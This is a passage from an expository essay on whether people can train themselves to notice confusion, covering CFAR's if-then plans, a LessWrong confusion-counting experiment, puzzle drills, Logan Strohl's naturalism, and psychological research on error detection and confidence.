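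In the chatroom, Yudkowsky could have written "Crews take in everyone who calls" and "This crew left a man with chest pains at home" without deciding which was false. With both lines in front of him, he might have seen that his memory of calm doctors explained why the crew was not worried, but not why it would risk a lawsuit. Someone who can fill in only one of the lines has probably found a gap in her knowledge rather than a conflict.

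For the rehearsal, CFAR recommends ten complete run-throughs with closed eyes, "not three or five". A person might picture the flight email, read the word "tomorrow", hear herself think "I guess they send these early", and then write "My flight is on Thursday" above "The email says Wednesday". She should probably vary the scene, because confusion arises in many different circumstances. Even with the narrower task of closing a particular door properly, one LessWrong reader who had rehearsed it still forgot when carrying something heavy, talking to someone or wheeling a scooter through.

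When a habit keeps going wrong, CFAR also suggests watching for three moments: shortly before the mistake, during it, and just after it. For a driver with a temper, the first might be entering the slip road at rush hour. For the listener in the chatroom, the first would be a stranger telling a story and asking for advice, the second would be the thought "it must be nothing", and the third would come after he had pressed Enter. Noticing at the third moment is still useful, because he could write again to ask why the crew had left.

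### The research behind the plans

CFAR took the method from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who calls if-then plans implementation intentions. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast them with goal intentions, which only name a desired result. "I want to notice when I'm confused" is a goal intention, and it leaves open when to act and what to do. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, researchers assume that an if-then plan makes the expected situation easier to recognise and links it to the response so firmly that the response starts almost by itself.

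CFAR labels its chapter on the subject "Established and confirmed" and cites a 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, which found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found benefits of between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the type of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions* gives that paper's overall average as 0.36 and its figure for behaviour as 0.27. Studies that find no benefit often go unpublished, and two ways of correcting for this gave overall averages of 0.35 and 0.15.

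If the effect size were 0.65, the average person with a plan would do better than 74% of people without one. At 0.36 the figure would be 64%, and at 0.15 it would be 56%, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect is probably real, but it looks smaller in the newer evidence than in CFAR's handbook.

Most of the familiar tests concern everyday behavior such as exercise, diet, voting and medical appointments. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those who got no call. In an English study of 114 women, 92% of those who planned how to book a cervical screening attended, compared with 69% of the others. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* adds schoolwork, relations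 with other people, and executive functioning, the set of mental skills that includes self-control.

Noticing confusion is not among these, although some research comes closer. Sheeran and colleagues include plans whose response is a mental procedure or a sentence people say to themselves. A 2017 study by Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer found that people who had made an if-then plan to deliberate adjusted their decisions more when new information became available. This is close to what CFAR wants, but by supplying the new information, the experimenters had already done part of the noticing for the participants.

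Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans, used the if-then form and cared about the goal. In *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, Chou puts the effect at 0.45 with rehearsal and 0.33 without. This supports CFAR's advice to rehearse, though not the number ten. Chou also says that a vague cue such as "if I have some free time" gives no benefit over an ordinary intention. If so, confusion is an awkward trigger because people often feel it only vaguely, and a specific phrase may work better.

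### Counting confusion for 35 days

In 2014 a LessWrong user tried to train themselves to notice confusion with a method from cognitive behavioural therapy. Therapists sometimes ask patients to count a habit, such as dismissing compliments, by pressing a button on a wrist counter. Pressing it rewards the patient for noticing and gives them a moment to respond differently. The user put a counter on their phone's home screen and pressed it whenever they noticed they were confused.

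They counted only unresolved conflicts between things they believed. Not understanding something didn't count, and neither did a conflict they had resolved before they could press the button. They tried to encounter a similar amount of confusion each working day by working the same number of hours and spreading their reading and seminars evenly. The night before starting, they practised for a couple of hours on a difficult paper, looking for conflicts within it and with what they already knew.

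They had guessed that they met such conflicts several times a day. Over 35 days they counted about 150, or 4.3 a day. By the third week the daily average had risen by about 1.1, one standard deviation of the weekly mean, and it stayed at least that high in weeks four and five.

The user first calculated that this would rarely happen by chance. If the first week showed the true average, each later week would have about a 16% chance of being that far above it, and the probability of three in a row would be 0.16³, or 0.004. But seven days give only a rough estimate of an average, and if the first week happened to be poor, all three later weeks would look good by comparison. A commenter simulated 100,000 runs of the experiment in which the true rate never changed. Weeks three to five were all that far above the first week in 8,296 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.083. A standard test for an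 upward trend gave 0.076. The user agreed with the correction.

Even a real rise in the count would not show that the user had become better at detecting confusion. Suppose she catches four of the ten real conflicts in a day. If her count later rises to six, she may have caught two more, or she may have pressed the button twice when nothing was wrong. The later day may also have had 15 conflicts, of which she caught the same 40%.

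The rate of conflicts seems to have varied from day to day. If they had come at random at a steady rate of 4.3 a day, the daily counts would have had a standard deviation of about 2.1, but it was 2.8. At first the user counted fewer on days without demanding work. They also counted about one more for each extra hour of sleep the night before, though this was barely significant (p = 0.043). The user raised two other doubts: they might just have become better at remembering to press the button, and they wanted an impressive result to post.

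An experiment on if-then plans is somewhat reassuring about the false presses. Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) describe work by Webb and Sheeran in which people who had made a plan responded faster to a critical cue without responding more often to similar ones. But those people knew exactly which cue to look for, and nobody can specify their next confusion in advance.

A rise or fall in the count is also hard to interpret. A therapist expects a patient's count to rise as the patient gets better at noticing the bad habit, then fall as the habit fades. Someone who resolves her confusions should develop better models and so find fewer conflicts, unless she moves on to harder material. A falling count could therefore mean that she is learning or that she has stopped paying attention.

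The user's reflections were more encouraging than the numbers. The user reported that nothing they had counted turned out to be unimportant. Noticing one conflict helped them save a batch of cookies from a recipe with the wrong baking time, and noticing another led them to work out where they were instead of following the group. That would be impressive, but they wrote down only a handful of the cases, so the judgment rests mostly on memory, and it may also reflect their strict counting rule. Another LessWrong writer, after a year of practice, described a constant flow of tiny mysteries. For example, a companion got up from dinner, supposedly to fetch water, but left his cup on the tray. The writer was right that the explanation didn't fit, but the companion had only gone to speak to a teacher, which hardly mattered to anyone else.

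### Puzzles and phrases

Puzzles provide plenty of confusion in a short time, and they show the solver whether an idea works. Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on solving confusing problems, recommends *Baba Is You*, a video game in which players change the rules of each level by pushing words around. At first, people just play and make a tally mark whenever they notice one of seven mental states, then go back to the puzzle. The states include surprise, confusion, boredom, being stuck, and having an insight. Once people can notice a state reliably, they attach an action to it. The table gives some of the cues and actions Arnold uses himself.

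| Cue | What it may indicate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes open wide, "oh!" | Surprise | Check whether you are also confused |
| One thought doesn't quite connect to the next, and attention drifts to an easier part | Confusion | Write down what is confusing, as precisely as possible, or explain it to someone |
| "Huh" or "weird" | A small oddity | In a puzzle, note it and ask what it might imply |
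| "Eh, it'll be fine" | Doubt about the current approach | Start listing other approaches |
| The same thought for the third time | Being stuck | List ways of working on the problem, not solutions |

The first two rows belong together because surprise often accompanies confusion and is easier to notice. Arnold finds confusion murky and uncomfortable, and thinks people tend to turn their attention away from it. The fourth row is perhaps the most useful in everyday life, since "it'll be fine" is also what people tell themselves when they dismiss a doubt.

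People can recognise phrases like these without first deciding what they feel, but someone else's phrases may not suit them. The user with the phone counter experienced most confusion without words, as a tension between concepts, and Arnold expects people to have to discover their own cues. They can look for these by working backwards from a confusion they missed. CFAR suggests asking what happened in the thirty seconds before a change of mood, and asking the same question might reveal the "I guess" that came just before a bad explanation.

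Arnold extends this backward search to insights. After solving part of a puzzle, the player lists the thoughts that led there, then tries to fill the gaps. In an example he made up, a player first remembers only being stuck and then having an idea. On reflection, she recalls thinking that part of the map made no sense, glancing at it again, and realising its strange shape was a clue. She can then practise looking harder at whatever seems senseless. The exercise depends on remembering thoughts that lasted less than a second, and Arnold admits his only advice is to try hard. Players may well invent a plausible sequence instead. He often has beginners write down their thoughts while solving instead. He considers this about 40% as good for a workshop, but it needs little training and leaves a record unaffected by hindsight.

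One reader objected that meditation teaches people to notice experiences without reacting automatically, while Arnold trains automatic reactions. Arnold replied that noticing without reacting is also worth learning, because a quick reaction changes the state a person is trying to observe. But he said the benefits take a long time to appear. Logan Strohl's naturalism, a much longer practice of patient observation, emphasizes that kind of noticing more.

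A bigger problem is that puzzles reward suspicion too often. Designers put odd details into a level for a reason, so investigating them is nearly always useful. Arnold acknowledges that ordinary life has more oddities than anyone can follow up. Someone who has learned from games to treat every oddity as a clue may investigate too many that don't matter, such as a cup left on a tray.

A "spot the fakes" test deals with this by including material with no errors. One person collects some research findings, reverses a few of them, and asks the others to mark the false ones. Yudkowsky's list of findings about soldiers was a similar trick, but he had reversed every item, so a reader who distrusted everything would have scored full marks. In a mixed list, that reader would also reject the true findings. The test can therefore measure both misses and false alarms, which a phone counter can't. It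 still leaves out the hardest part of the flight email, because test takers know there are errors to find.

### Does the training carry over?

Someone may become good at puzzles or lists of findings and still accept a forced explanation at work. So far, most of the evidence that these drills help outside the exercises comes from people who have done or taught them.

CFAR writes that trigger-action planning has been useful to most of its alumni for many kinds of problems. A LessWrong reader asked how anyone knew this. A defender of the technique, who had heard alumni's reports directly, cited surveys after workshops, conversations with participants in later years, and how often alumni still mentioned it. He argued that if hundreds of people single out one technique from many, the most reasonable explanation is that it helped them. The reader replied that a technique can feel useful without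 being useful, and that many sensible people strongly believe in worthless supplements.

Alumni reports are some evidence that the techniques help, since alumni can tell whether they still use a technique, and many people would presumably drop one that did nothing. But people who attend a workshop want to improve and may have improved anyway, so their reports should be compared with those of similar people who did not attend. Those who found the workshop useless may also be less likely to stay in touch. Self-reports may also inflate the apparent benefit. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, an earlier review of planning and health found effects of 0.14 to 0.37 standard deviations on objectively measured behaviour and 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour.

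The reports also concern trigger-action plans in general, and a person can value the plans for helping her remember her keys without ever having used one to notice confusion. But in 2013, CFAR asked newsletter subscribers about its checklist of habits, starting with those for noticing confusion, and invited them to send in stories of using them. Such stories show that some people use the habits, but not how often people fail to notice their confusion, because they can only report those failures if the error came to light later.

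CFAR's most informative follow-up may be the one that found people feeling guilty in the lift, because it exposed a fault in the lesson that CFAR then changed. Drills for noticing confusion could have a similar fault. Someone could train herself to think "I notice that I am confused", enjoy having noticed, and carry on as before. Writing down the two conflicting beliefs makes that harder, and a teacher could check the notes to see whether the student had found any real conflicts.

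Arnold believes that years of these exercises have made him better at debugging code and at thinking in general, but he says this is hard to prove and easy to be deluded about. He left noticing out of his main workshops because its benefits take so long to appear. When he offered it as an optional session, everyone joined in and it went well, and one participant said that unpacking insights had gone from seeming "kinda fake" to "extremely real". When he described the session, he had not yet checked whether it had any lasting effect.

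*Retrospective on teaching rationality workshops* argues that people learn such skills by doing structured exercises, not by reading explanations. That is plausible, but even a well-run exercise can train a skill that people don't use outside the workshop. To test whether they use it, a workshop with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery. Some months later, it could send all the applicants a few routine emails, including one with a date that contradicts an earlier message, and compare how many admitted and rejected applicants write back to ask about it.

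## Naturalism, a practice of patient observation

A drill trains a response to confusion that a person already feels. It can't help a student who sees a black three of hearts as an ordinary spade, because the student never has the thought "that's odd" that would trigger the response. Logan Strohl, a LessWrong writer who used to work with CFAR, developed naturalism, a slower practice that is closer to what that student needs. Strohl writes in *Look At What's In Front Of You* (2023) that it brings awareness to experiences that were always available but that people discard because of their preconceptions.

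Strohl calls the practice naturalism, alluding to the naturalists of the nineteenth century, as *Catching the Spark* explains. The idea is to study one's own thinking as John James Audubon studied birds. Philosophers use the word differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the term has no very precise meaning today, but the American philosophers who adopted it in the first half of the twentieth century held that nothing exists beyond nature and that science should investigate everything, including the "human spirit". Some LessWrong readers found Strohl's name for the practice confusing, and Strohl has considered changing it.

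### The motto

Strohl (2022), in *Intro to Naturalism*, sums up the practice in one sentence: "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation."

The territory is the world itself, as opposed to a person's map of it. Everyone uses concepts to simplify the world, and Strohl worries about the ones that don't look like simplifications. People who find the Great Bear in the night sky know there is no bear there, but the concept of an eraser is so much like an actual eraser that people forget it leaves anything out. A wristwatch can mislead in a similar way, because it shows a definite time even when it is slightly wrong. Strohl likes the saying that a man with one watch knows what time it is and a man with two is never sure, because it is a reminder "to be confused, in an appropriate fashion".

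Strohl uses "knowing" to mean something like a field biologist's deep familiarity with a few organisms, rather than skill at classifying many. Observation is direct to the extent that it doesn't pass through existing concepts or other people's accounts, though Strohl claims only that it can be relatively unfiltered. *Introducing the Nuts and Bolts Of Naturalism* (Strohl, 2023) describes patience as a long series of small, consistent efforts to observe. Strohl thinks that without patience, a person ends up with a collection of tricks that they use when it is convenient and not when it matters.

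The introductory essays explain the motto without defending it. Strohl says outright that they will present no evidence and answer no counterarguments.

### The phases of a study

The how-to essays in *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism* take a student through some preparation and then four phases. Strohl says the whole programme has so far taken people about three months.

To prepare, the student needs to be curious about something specific and to practise "original seeing", which means looking at a familiar thing without repeating old thoughts about it. *Getting Started With Naturalism* suggests, among other ways to begin, spending a week just noticing smells, or carrying a notebook and writing down anything that seems related to the topic. Someone who is desperate to fix a problem first has to restate it as something to understand.

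The first phase is to locate a fulcrum experience, a set of sensations that would change how the student relates to the topic if the student observed them closely. In one of Strohl's examples, the question is what leads a person to form beliefs, besides trying to guess the truth. Strohl looks for a relevant memory and recalls getting a bad grade on a first logic exam at college, going to an empty chapel to cry, and thinking "I can't be a philosopher". That conclusion seems to have been an attempt to relieve discomfort, so such attempts are a good place to look for a fulcrum experience.

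The student then works out what the experience would feel like on an ordinary day, perhaps while doing the dishes. Strohl's guesses include ignoring something, running away from something, and reaching for a particular outcome. The student picks one to three of these and taps a leg whenever one occurs. This is a trigger-action plan whose only action is to notice. If the chosen sensation seems dull after a day or two, the student tries another. The search can take a few days but commonly takes two to four weeks.

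Strohl knows that psychologists call forming beliefs to relieve discomfort "motivated reasoning." But people can't learn from the name what it is like while it is happening.

Strohl calls the second phase "getting your eyes on", after a trick for hunting morels, which are brown mushrooms that grow on a brown forest floor. A hunter who finds the first one doesn't pick it straight away. Similarly, the student pauses when the experience occurs and observes it in as much detail as possible. Observation gradually replaces whatever the student would usually do next.

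In the third phase, collection, the student tries to notice every instance of the experience. *Naturalist Collection* recommends keeping a daily tally and trying to beat one's highest score. At first people remember the experience only when they think back over the day. With practice they notice it moments afterwards, then while it is happening, and eventually just before it starts. The phase lasts from a week to a few months, until the tallies level off. Many successful studies end there, because seeing the problem clearly has already solved it.

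Students who have trouble noticing an experience can predict what it will feel like, observe it when it comes, and correct the prediction, which has to be an imagined sensation. Base rate neglect, for example, means judging how likely something is without considering how common it is. Students can't watch for it directly, because nobody can feel themselves not thinking about something. Strohl guesses that from the inside it feels like a circular preoccupation with how well the details fit together, with a small burst of pleasure at each match. Confusion also has to be described by how it feels. Yudkowsky could notice "this feels a little forced" in the chatroom, but not "my model is wrong", which describes the error as an outsider would see it.

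If an experience is too rare or too upsetting to study in daily life, the student can build a "toy", a low-stakes situation that produces a milder version on demand. Strohl studied failure by playing a puzzle game on a phone and paying attention to every tiny mistake.

The student tries to act differently only in the last phase, experimentation. Strohl tends to agree to other people's suggestions when overwhelmed, and learned to recognise a feeling of drifting just before saying yes. The possible experiments included saying "Beep!", reciting a poem, doing a handstand and asking for a minute to think. Strohl would start by asking for the minute, then count their fingers and watch what happens. The new action only has to interrupt the habit, even if it improves nothing, so that the student learns that other responses are possible. This phase has no clear end and usually fades into the background.

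### Why change comes last

When the television in Strohl's childhood home lost its picture, the family would hit it, move the aerial or stand in a different part of the room until something worked. Strohl doesn't object to this when little is at stake. But with a stubborn problem, a person who starts by changing things doesn't know which moments matter. After weeks of collecting observations, the student can recognise the right moment just before it arrives.

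What people perceive also limits what they think of doing. Someone who believes a teacup is empty won't consider drinking from it. Scientific tests are limited in the same way, because people design and interpret them using the concepts they already have. If those concepts are confused enough, no result will make sense. Strohl therefore sees naturalism as preparation for science, not a rival to it.

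One LessWrong reader objected that everybody starts with observation anyway, and that experiments are valuable because they reveal causes. Another replied that most people observe once, badly, then form a stereotype and keep noticing the stereotype. That is a fair description of how people behave, and the card experiment gives it some support, but it doesn't answer the point about causes. Strohl writes that someone who can watch an experience unfold doesn't have to guess how it happens. That goes too far, because an event that always comes first need not be the cause. If a student feels restless before every bad decision, tiredness may be causing both. Finding out would take an experiment designed to test causes, and Strohl's are designed to loosen habits.

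### Two examples

Strohl used to assume that courage meant doing things one is afraid of. Fear turned out to be a fulcrum experience for this topic. By observing it closely, Strohl learned that people, or at least Strohl, can react to fear in a range of ways. Courage came to seem to depend less on which actions a person takes than on where the actions come from and how they relate to the person's values. Because the study changed what Strohl means by "courage", it's hard to say what would show that the new view is more accurate than the old one.

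A second example, *Why Is History So Boring?* (2021), is easier to check. It is an open letter from Strohl, then 32, to their middle-school self. It is much shorter than a full study and has no collection phase, but it covers the whole process from a mistaken belief to a change in behaviour. For most of their life, Strohl had reacted to history books with anger at the author and sometimes a feeling of betrayal.

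Strohl reads a sentence about Heinrich Berlin, a scholar who analysed the inscriptions on a sarcophagus in 1958, and records the reaction to each phrase. "In 1958" produces irritation and an urge to skip ahead. Strohl asks what came just before the irritation, and finds something like reaching into soft garden soil and hitting a buried rock. Berlin's name feels like another rock, and knowing that most names in a history book appear only once or twice makes it worse. By the time Strohl reaches the name of a temple, Strohl is exhausted and ready to give up.

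For comparison, Strohl looks up an unfamiliar word, "jentacular", which means "relating to an early breakfast". Even before opening the dictionary, Strohl feels a sense of searching, as if the mind had cleared a space in the shape of a definition. Reading a sentence from a novel feels quite different, because Strohl only has to let the images come.

These observations suggest that Strohl had been reading history as if it were a novel, waiting for the author to do the work, when a history book is more like a dictionary, a place to look for answers. So Strohl now writes a list of questions before reading. While trying to find out where chocolate comes from, Strohl wondered what was happening in Europe at the same time. When the book dated San Lorenzo, an ancient Mexican city, to about 1500 BC, Strohl still stumbled slightly over the number. But it now answered a question, and Strohl could place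 it roughly a thousand years before ancient Greece.

The irritation was a sign that Strohl had a false expectation about what kind of book this was. A drill would probably have missed it, because Strohl felt annoyed, not confused, and blamed the author. The diagnosis is less certain than the letter suggests. Strohl wrote the letter about three days after discovering the new way of reading, so the conclusion may have shaped the observations. Strohl had also become interested in chocolate, and interest alone might make dates less tedious. Reading one dull chapter with a list of questions and another without one would help separate the two explanations.

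### Objections

Some readers could not see what the method adds. One asked whether it contained anything beyond the obvious advice to pay attention and notice things. Strohl replied that attention can be redistributed but hardly increased, so the skill is in choosing what to attend to and when. That answers the question, but the same reader later reported making no progress with the essays. Another reader found it hard to explain, without being rude, how little sense the essays made.

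The practice also takes a lot of time and effort. Strohl admits that one of the preparatory procedures "can be quite a slog", and would like everyone to begin with a month-long course of nature study. LessWrong's list of posts on naturalism includes *The Sense of Physical Necessity*, a 2024 demonstration of a complete study whose fourth part is titled "Mud and Despair". Strohl also advises students to leave time each day when they could be bored, for example by walking without headphones or keeping their phone in a bag on the train. Strohl suggested that a reader who found constant observation overwhelming start with just one gesture, such as snapping their fingers at any possible confusion.

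A more serious worry is that introspection may create what it reports. A student who has spent weeks imagining a feeling of "reaching", and who scores a point for each instance, is primed and motivated to find more of them. *Naturalist Collection* concedes that keeping score skews the data, but says that students with high early tallies later become far better at catching instances that arise on their own. But nobody else can count those instances, so a rising tally is as hard to interpret as the one on the phone counter. Students also find themselves tapping for experiences that "shouldn't count". Strohl suspects that their perception is improving faster than their concepts, but the students may just be applying a looser standard.

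One reader suggested that most people invent much of what they say they experience, and that Strohl's descriptions sound strange because they are more accurate. Strohl thought this a good guess. It may be right, but an unfamiliar description can be invented too. In arguing for starting with nature, Strohl says it is hard to make things up about newts because observing a real one will soon prove you wrong. There is no such check on a description of a feeling of "reaching". But someone who studies confusion can write down each instance and check later whether anything was actually wrong, whatever the feeling itself represents.

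Because the observations are private, other people also have trouble judging whether they made a difference. One commenter compared this to mathematics, where researchers publish their proofs but say little about the intuitions behind them. People can describe introspection as essential to a discovery when it might have been unnecessary. Strohl once made part of the process public by asking workshop participants to snap their fingers whenever they noticed something new about an object. The snapping showed who was stuck, but not whether the others had really seen anything new.

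No controlled trials have tested naturalism. About two dozen people took Strohl's online nature course in 2021, and Strohl called their feedback promising but said more data was needed. One student reported having "skills I didn't before". In *Naturalist Collection*, Strohl describes the evidence from students as anecdotal, small in quantity and heavily biased towards people who want to study naturalism.

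The favourable reviews on LessWrong are mostly about the ideas. One reviewer, who had not yet read all the how-to essays, valued them as a rare attempt to teach people to generate true hypotheses, since most advice is about evaluating hypotheses they already have. Another praised the introduction for welcoming people who don't share the site's usual analytical temperament. A third thought it contained a core part of rationality, but had not yet had time to try following its guidance. Strohl replied, with a smile, that it didn't really contain any guidance. A reader who had just finished a PhD and begun to practise reported that, after a few weeks of putting feelings and surroundings into words, they felt more connected to the world and enjoyed their days more. The reader did not mention catching any mistakes.

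## How reliable the feeling is

Drills and patient observation are worth the effort only if confusion is a better sign of error than calm is. Signal detection theory gives a way to measure this. Here, a hit is an error that makes a person feel confused, a miss is an error that doesn't, and a false alarm is confusion when the person's model is right.

### A hundred results

Suppose a researcher gets 100 results, of which 10 are flawed. She feels confused by 60% of the flawed results and 15% of the sound ones (these numbers are invented). On average, 6 flawed results and 13.5 sound ones will confuse her, so when she feels confused, the chance of a flaw is 6/19.5, or about 31%. The other 4 flawed results are among the 80.5 that don't confuse her, so when she doesn't feel confused, the chance of a flaw is about 5%.

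The results that confuse her are therefore sound about twice as often as they are flawed. Her confusion is still useful, because a result that confuses her is six times as likely to be flawed as one that doesn't.

These figures depend heavily on how common flaws are. Confusion is four times as likely with a flawed result as with a sound one, so it multiplies the odds of a flaw by four. If only one result in 100 were flawed, a confusing result would have a 4% chance of being flawed. If half were flawed, that chance would be 80%, and a result that caused no confusion would still have a 32% chance of being flawed.

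A detector can improve by becoming more sensitive or readier to respond, and the two are easy to mistake for each other. Sensitivity is how well the feeling separates flawed results from sound ones. Readiness to respond is how little strain it takes before she counts herself as confused. In the usual model, the strain she feels follows one bell curve for sound results and another, with a higher mean, for flawed ones. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Her hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 15% give a d′ of 1.29. The table shows the effect of changing her threshold or her sensitivity.

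| Researcher | Flaws noticed, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Chance of a flaw when confused | Chance of a flaw when untroubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.0 | 13.5 | 31% | 5% |
| Lower threshold | 7.9 | 27.8 | 22% | 3% |
| Higher threshold | 2.4 | 2.0 | 54% | 8% |
| Higher sensitivity (d′ = 2), same false alarms | 8.3 | 13.5 | 38% | 2% |

Someone who practises noticing confusion and then notices it more often may have moved to either the second row or the fourth. She will catch more errors in both cases, but in the second row she will also doubt twice as many correct results.

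### Do people sense their own mistakes?

The psychologist Wim De Neys has spent years looking for signs that people sense an error even while they are making it. In a typical problem, Jo was picked at random from a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out with friends, play loud music and drink beer. Most people say that Jo is a man because the description fits a stereotype, although the numbers favour a woman. A control version reverses the numbers so that they agree with the stereotype.

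De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (*Biased but in Doubt*, 2011) gave 247 Belgian students six problems of this kind and asked how confident they were in each answer, from 0% to 100%. The students gave the answer that fit the numbers on only 20% of the conflicting problems, compared with 95% of the control problems. But their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflicting problems, and the drop was the same for wrong answers alone. The drop also appeared on the first problem each student saw, before anyone could have learned to expect a trick.

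A second experiment, with 147 students and problems like the one about Linda the bank teller, showed a similar drop. In a third, confidence fell by 10% among 16-year-olds but only 4% among 13-year-olds, which suggests that people get better at sensing such conflicts as they grow up.

People seldom put this doubt into words. When De Neys and another colleague asked people to think aloud, those who followed the stereotype hardly ever mentioned how many men and women were in the group. Yet in a brain-imaging study, a region associated with detecting conflict was more active on the conflicting problems, even when people answered wrongly. A doubt that lowers confidence without becoming a thought is much like the faint strain Yudkowsky described, which the drills are meant to help people notice.

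Valerie Thompson and her colleagues have studied the opposite feeling, which they call the feeling of rightness. They ask people for the first answer that comes to mind and a rating of how right it feels, then let them think for as long as they like. People who give a low rating tend to think longer and are more likely to change their answer. However, the feeling depends a good deal on how quickly the first answer came to mind, and is only loosely related to whether that answer is correct.

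Even when people have doubts, they may keep the wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People who say 10 cents are less confident than people solving a version without the trap, according to *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). But Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies with 72,310 people, mostly on this puzzle, and found that people often keep the wrong answer despite any further thought the researchers could provoke. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), many do so even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicts it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions can be "very sticky"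 even when people put very little thought into them.

### What the drop in confidence measures

A drop in confidence that is reliable across hundreds of people can still be of little use to one person deciding whether to trust one answer. Among the 16-year-olds in De Neys's third experiment, confidence in the first problem varied between people with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If an individual's ratings varied as much from one problem to the next, a drop of ten points would give a d′ of only 0.5. Someone who doubted every answer for which her confidence fell below the midpoint between the two averages would catch 60% of her errors but also doubt 40% of her correct answers. If one answer in ten were wrong, 14% of the answers she doubted would be wrong. An individual's ratings may vary less than this, and she would then do better.

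Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, objects that sensing something odd about a problem is different from knowing that one's answer is wrong. If people knew they were wrong, he argues, their confidence should be low, not just lower than on easy problems. In some earlier studies, people who answered wrongly were still 85% or even 91.5% confident.

He compared trick problems, such as the bat and ball, with general-knowledge questions that contain no trap. In his first study, 59 students in Heidelberg thought they had solved an average of 2.41 of three trick problems, but they had solved 1.86. On ten general-knowledge questions, they slightly underestimated their score. They were as confident in their wrong answers to the trick problems as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions, and the same was true of 90 students in a second study.

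In two further studies, Mata compared trick problems with similar problems that had no trick. This time, people were less confident in wrong answers to the trick problems than in right answers to the others, so they had some sense of their errors. But in all four studies, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller for trick problems. The feeling that something is wrong is therefore weakest where it would be most useful, on problems with an attractive wrong answer. Mata thinks this is because people who answer wrongly are mostly unaware of any alternative. In earlier experiments, people became less confident in their answers after thinking of other answers someone might give, which is easy to try before trusting a feeling of certainty.

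Other critics doubt that error causes the drop in confidence. In *Lax monitoring versus logical intuition* (2016), Balazs Aczel and his colleagues asked people how probable each option in Linda-type problems seemed. They found that the conflicting and control versions differ in how close the two options seem in probability. Since people are less confident when choosing between similar options, they could report different confidence in the two versions without having sensed any mistake. In *Determinants of Confidence in the bat & ball problem*, Szollosi, Bago and colleagues also looked for another cause, and found that confidence depended partly on how difficult the problem seemed and on whether people had checked their answer.

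The most instructive challenge comes from Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, who found people more confident where they made more mistakes. In their first experiment, they asked 94 students to judge whether conclusions followed from premises, assuming the premises were true. Compare these two arguments:

- Any animal with a beak is a bird. This animal is a bird. So it has a beak.
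- Any animal that meows is a dog. This animal is a dog. So it meows.

Neither conclusion follows. The first argument, for example, has a premise about what animals with beaks are, but none that every bird has a beak. If people sensed their errors, they should have felt uneasy about arguments like the first, where a believable conclusion makes a bad inference easy to accept. They judged only 28% of these arguments correctly, but their confidence averaged 72 out of 100. They judged 51% of arguments like the second correctly but were less confident, averaging 66.

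Kosourikhina and Handley think this happened because invalid arguments of this form seem valid to most people. When the researchers used nonsense words and a time limit, students accepted 66% of the invalid arguments and 73% of the valid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An argument that seems valid creates a conflict when its conclusion is absurd, as with the meowing dog, but not when its conclusion is true. When the researchers redid the analysis assuming that people took the invalid arguments for valid ones, the usual drop in confidence returned.

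On this account, the feeling comes from a conflict between a person's own intuitions, whichever of them is wrong. People can therefore sense an error only if it conflicts with something else they believe, even if they aren't aware of believing it. More practice at noticing feelings would not expose a mistake that fits everything else a person believes, but learning more about the subject might.

### Feelings that mislead

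Confusion often ends in an "aha", the sudden sense that everything fits. Solutions to ordinary puzzles are right more often when they come with this feeling. But experimenters can produce it artificially. Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues showed people factual claims in which one word was scrambled. People who unscrambled the word rated the claim as more likely to be true, even if it was false, and the effect was stronger when they reported an aha. Unscrambling the word gave them no evidence for the claim, so they had apparently transferred the feeling from the word to the claim.

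People can also have a false insight, an aha about a wrong solution. In later work, Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and their colleagues had people study lists of related words, then gave them anagrams that looked like another word on the same theme but spelled something else. Some people answered with the wrong word and felt a flash of insight. So a researcher who has been puzzled for a week and suddenly feels that everything fits should still test the new explanation, just as she would without the feeling.

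Conversely, people can feel doubt when nothing is wrong. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements about where cities are, printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to call the easily read statements true, so a bad photocopy may make a sound argument seem doubtful. Hard-to-read text doesn't seem to help readers find mistakes, either. In a small 2007 experiment, students made fewer mistakes on trick problems printed in a faint, awkward typeface, but the benefit disappeared when Meyer, Frederick and others combined that experiment with later attempts involving thousands of people.

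Tiredness could cause both false alarms and misses. A tired reader may lose track of the steps in a valid proof and feel confused by it, or may fail to notice a real contradiction. The LessWrong user with the phone counter seemed to count fewer confusions after sleeping little, which could mean more misses or fewer false alarms.

Unfamiliarity is probably the most common source of false alarms about what other people say. Yudkowsky knew about strokes but not migraines, so calm nurses seemed strange to him. A commenter on his chatroom post worried that readers would use the advice to dismiss true accounts of racism and sexism because they had never experienced anything similar. The commenter compared this to ignoring a bug report because the bug is hard to reproduce. Another commenter replied that people who ask "are you sure that was sexism" want better evidence, not certainty, and that mistaking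 innocent behaviour for sexism also does harm. Both points are compatible with taking confusion seriously. Someone who knows little about a subject should respond to a strange report by asking questions before deciding it is false.

### When to trust an expert's unease

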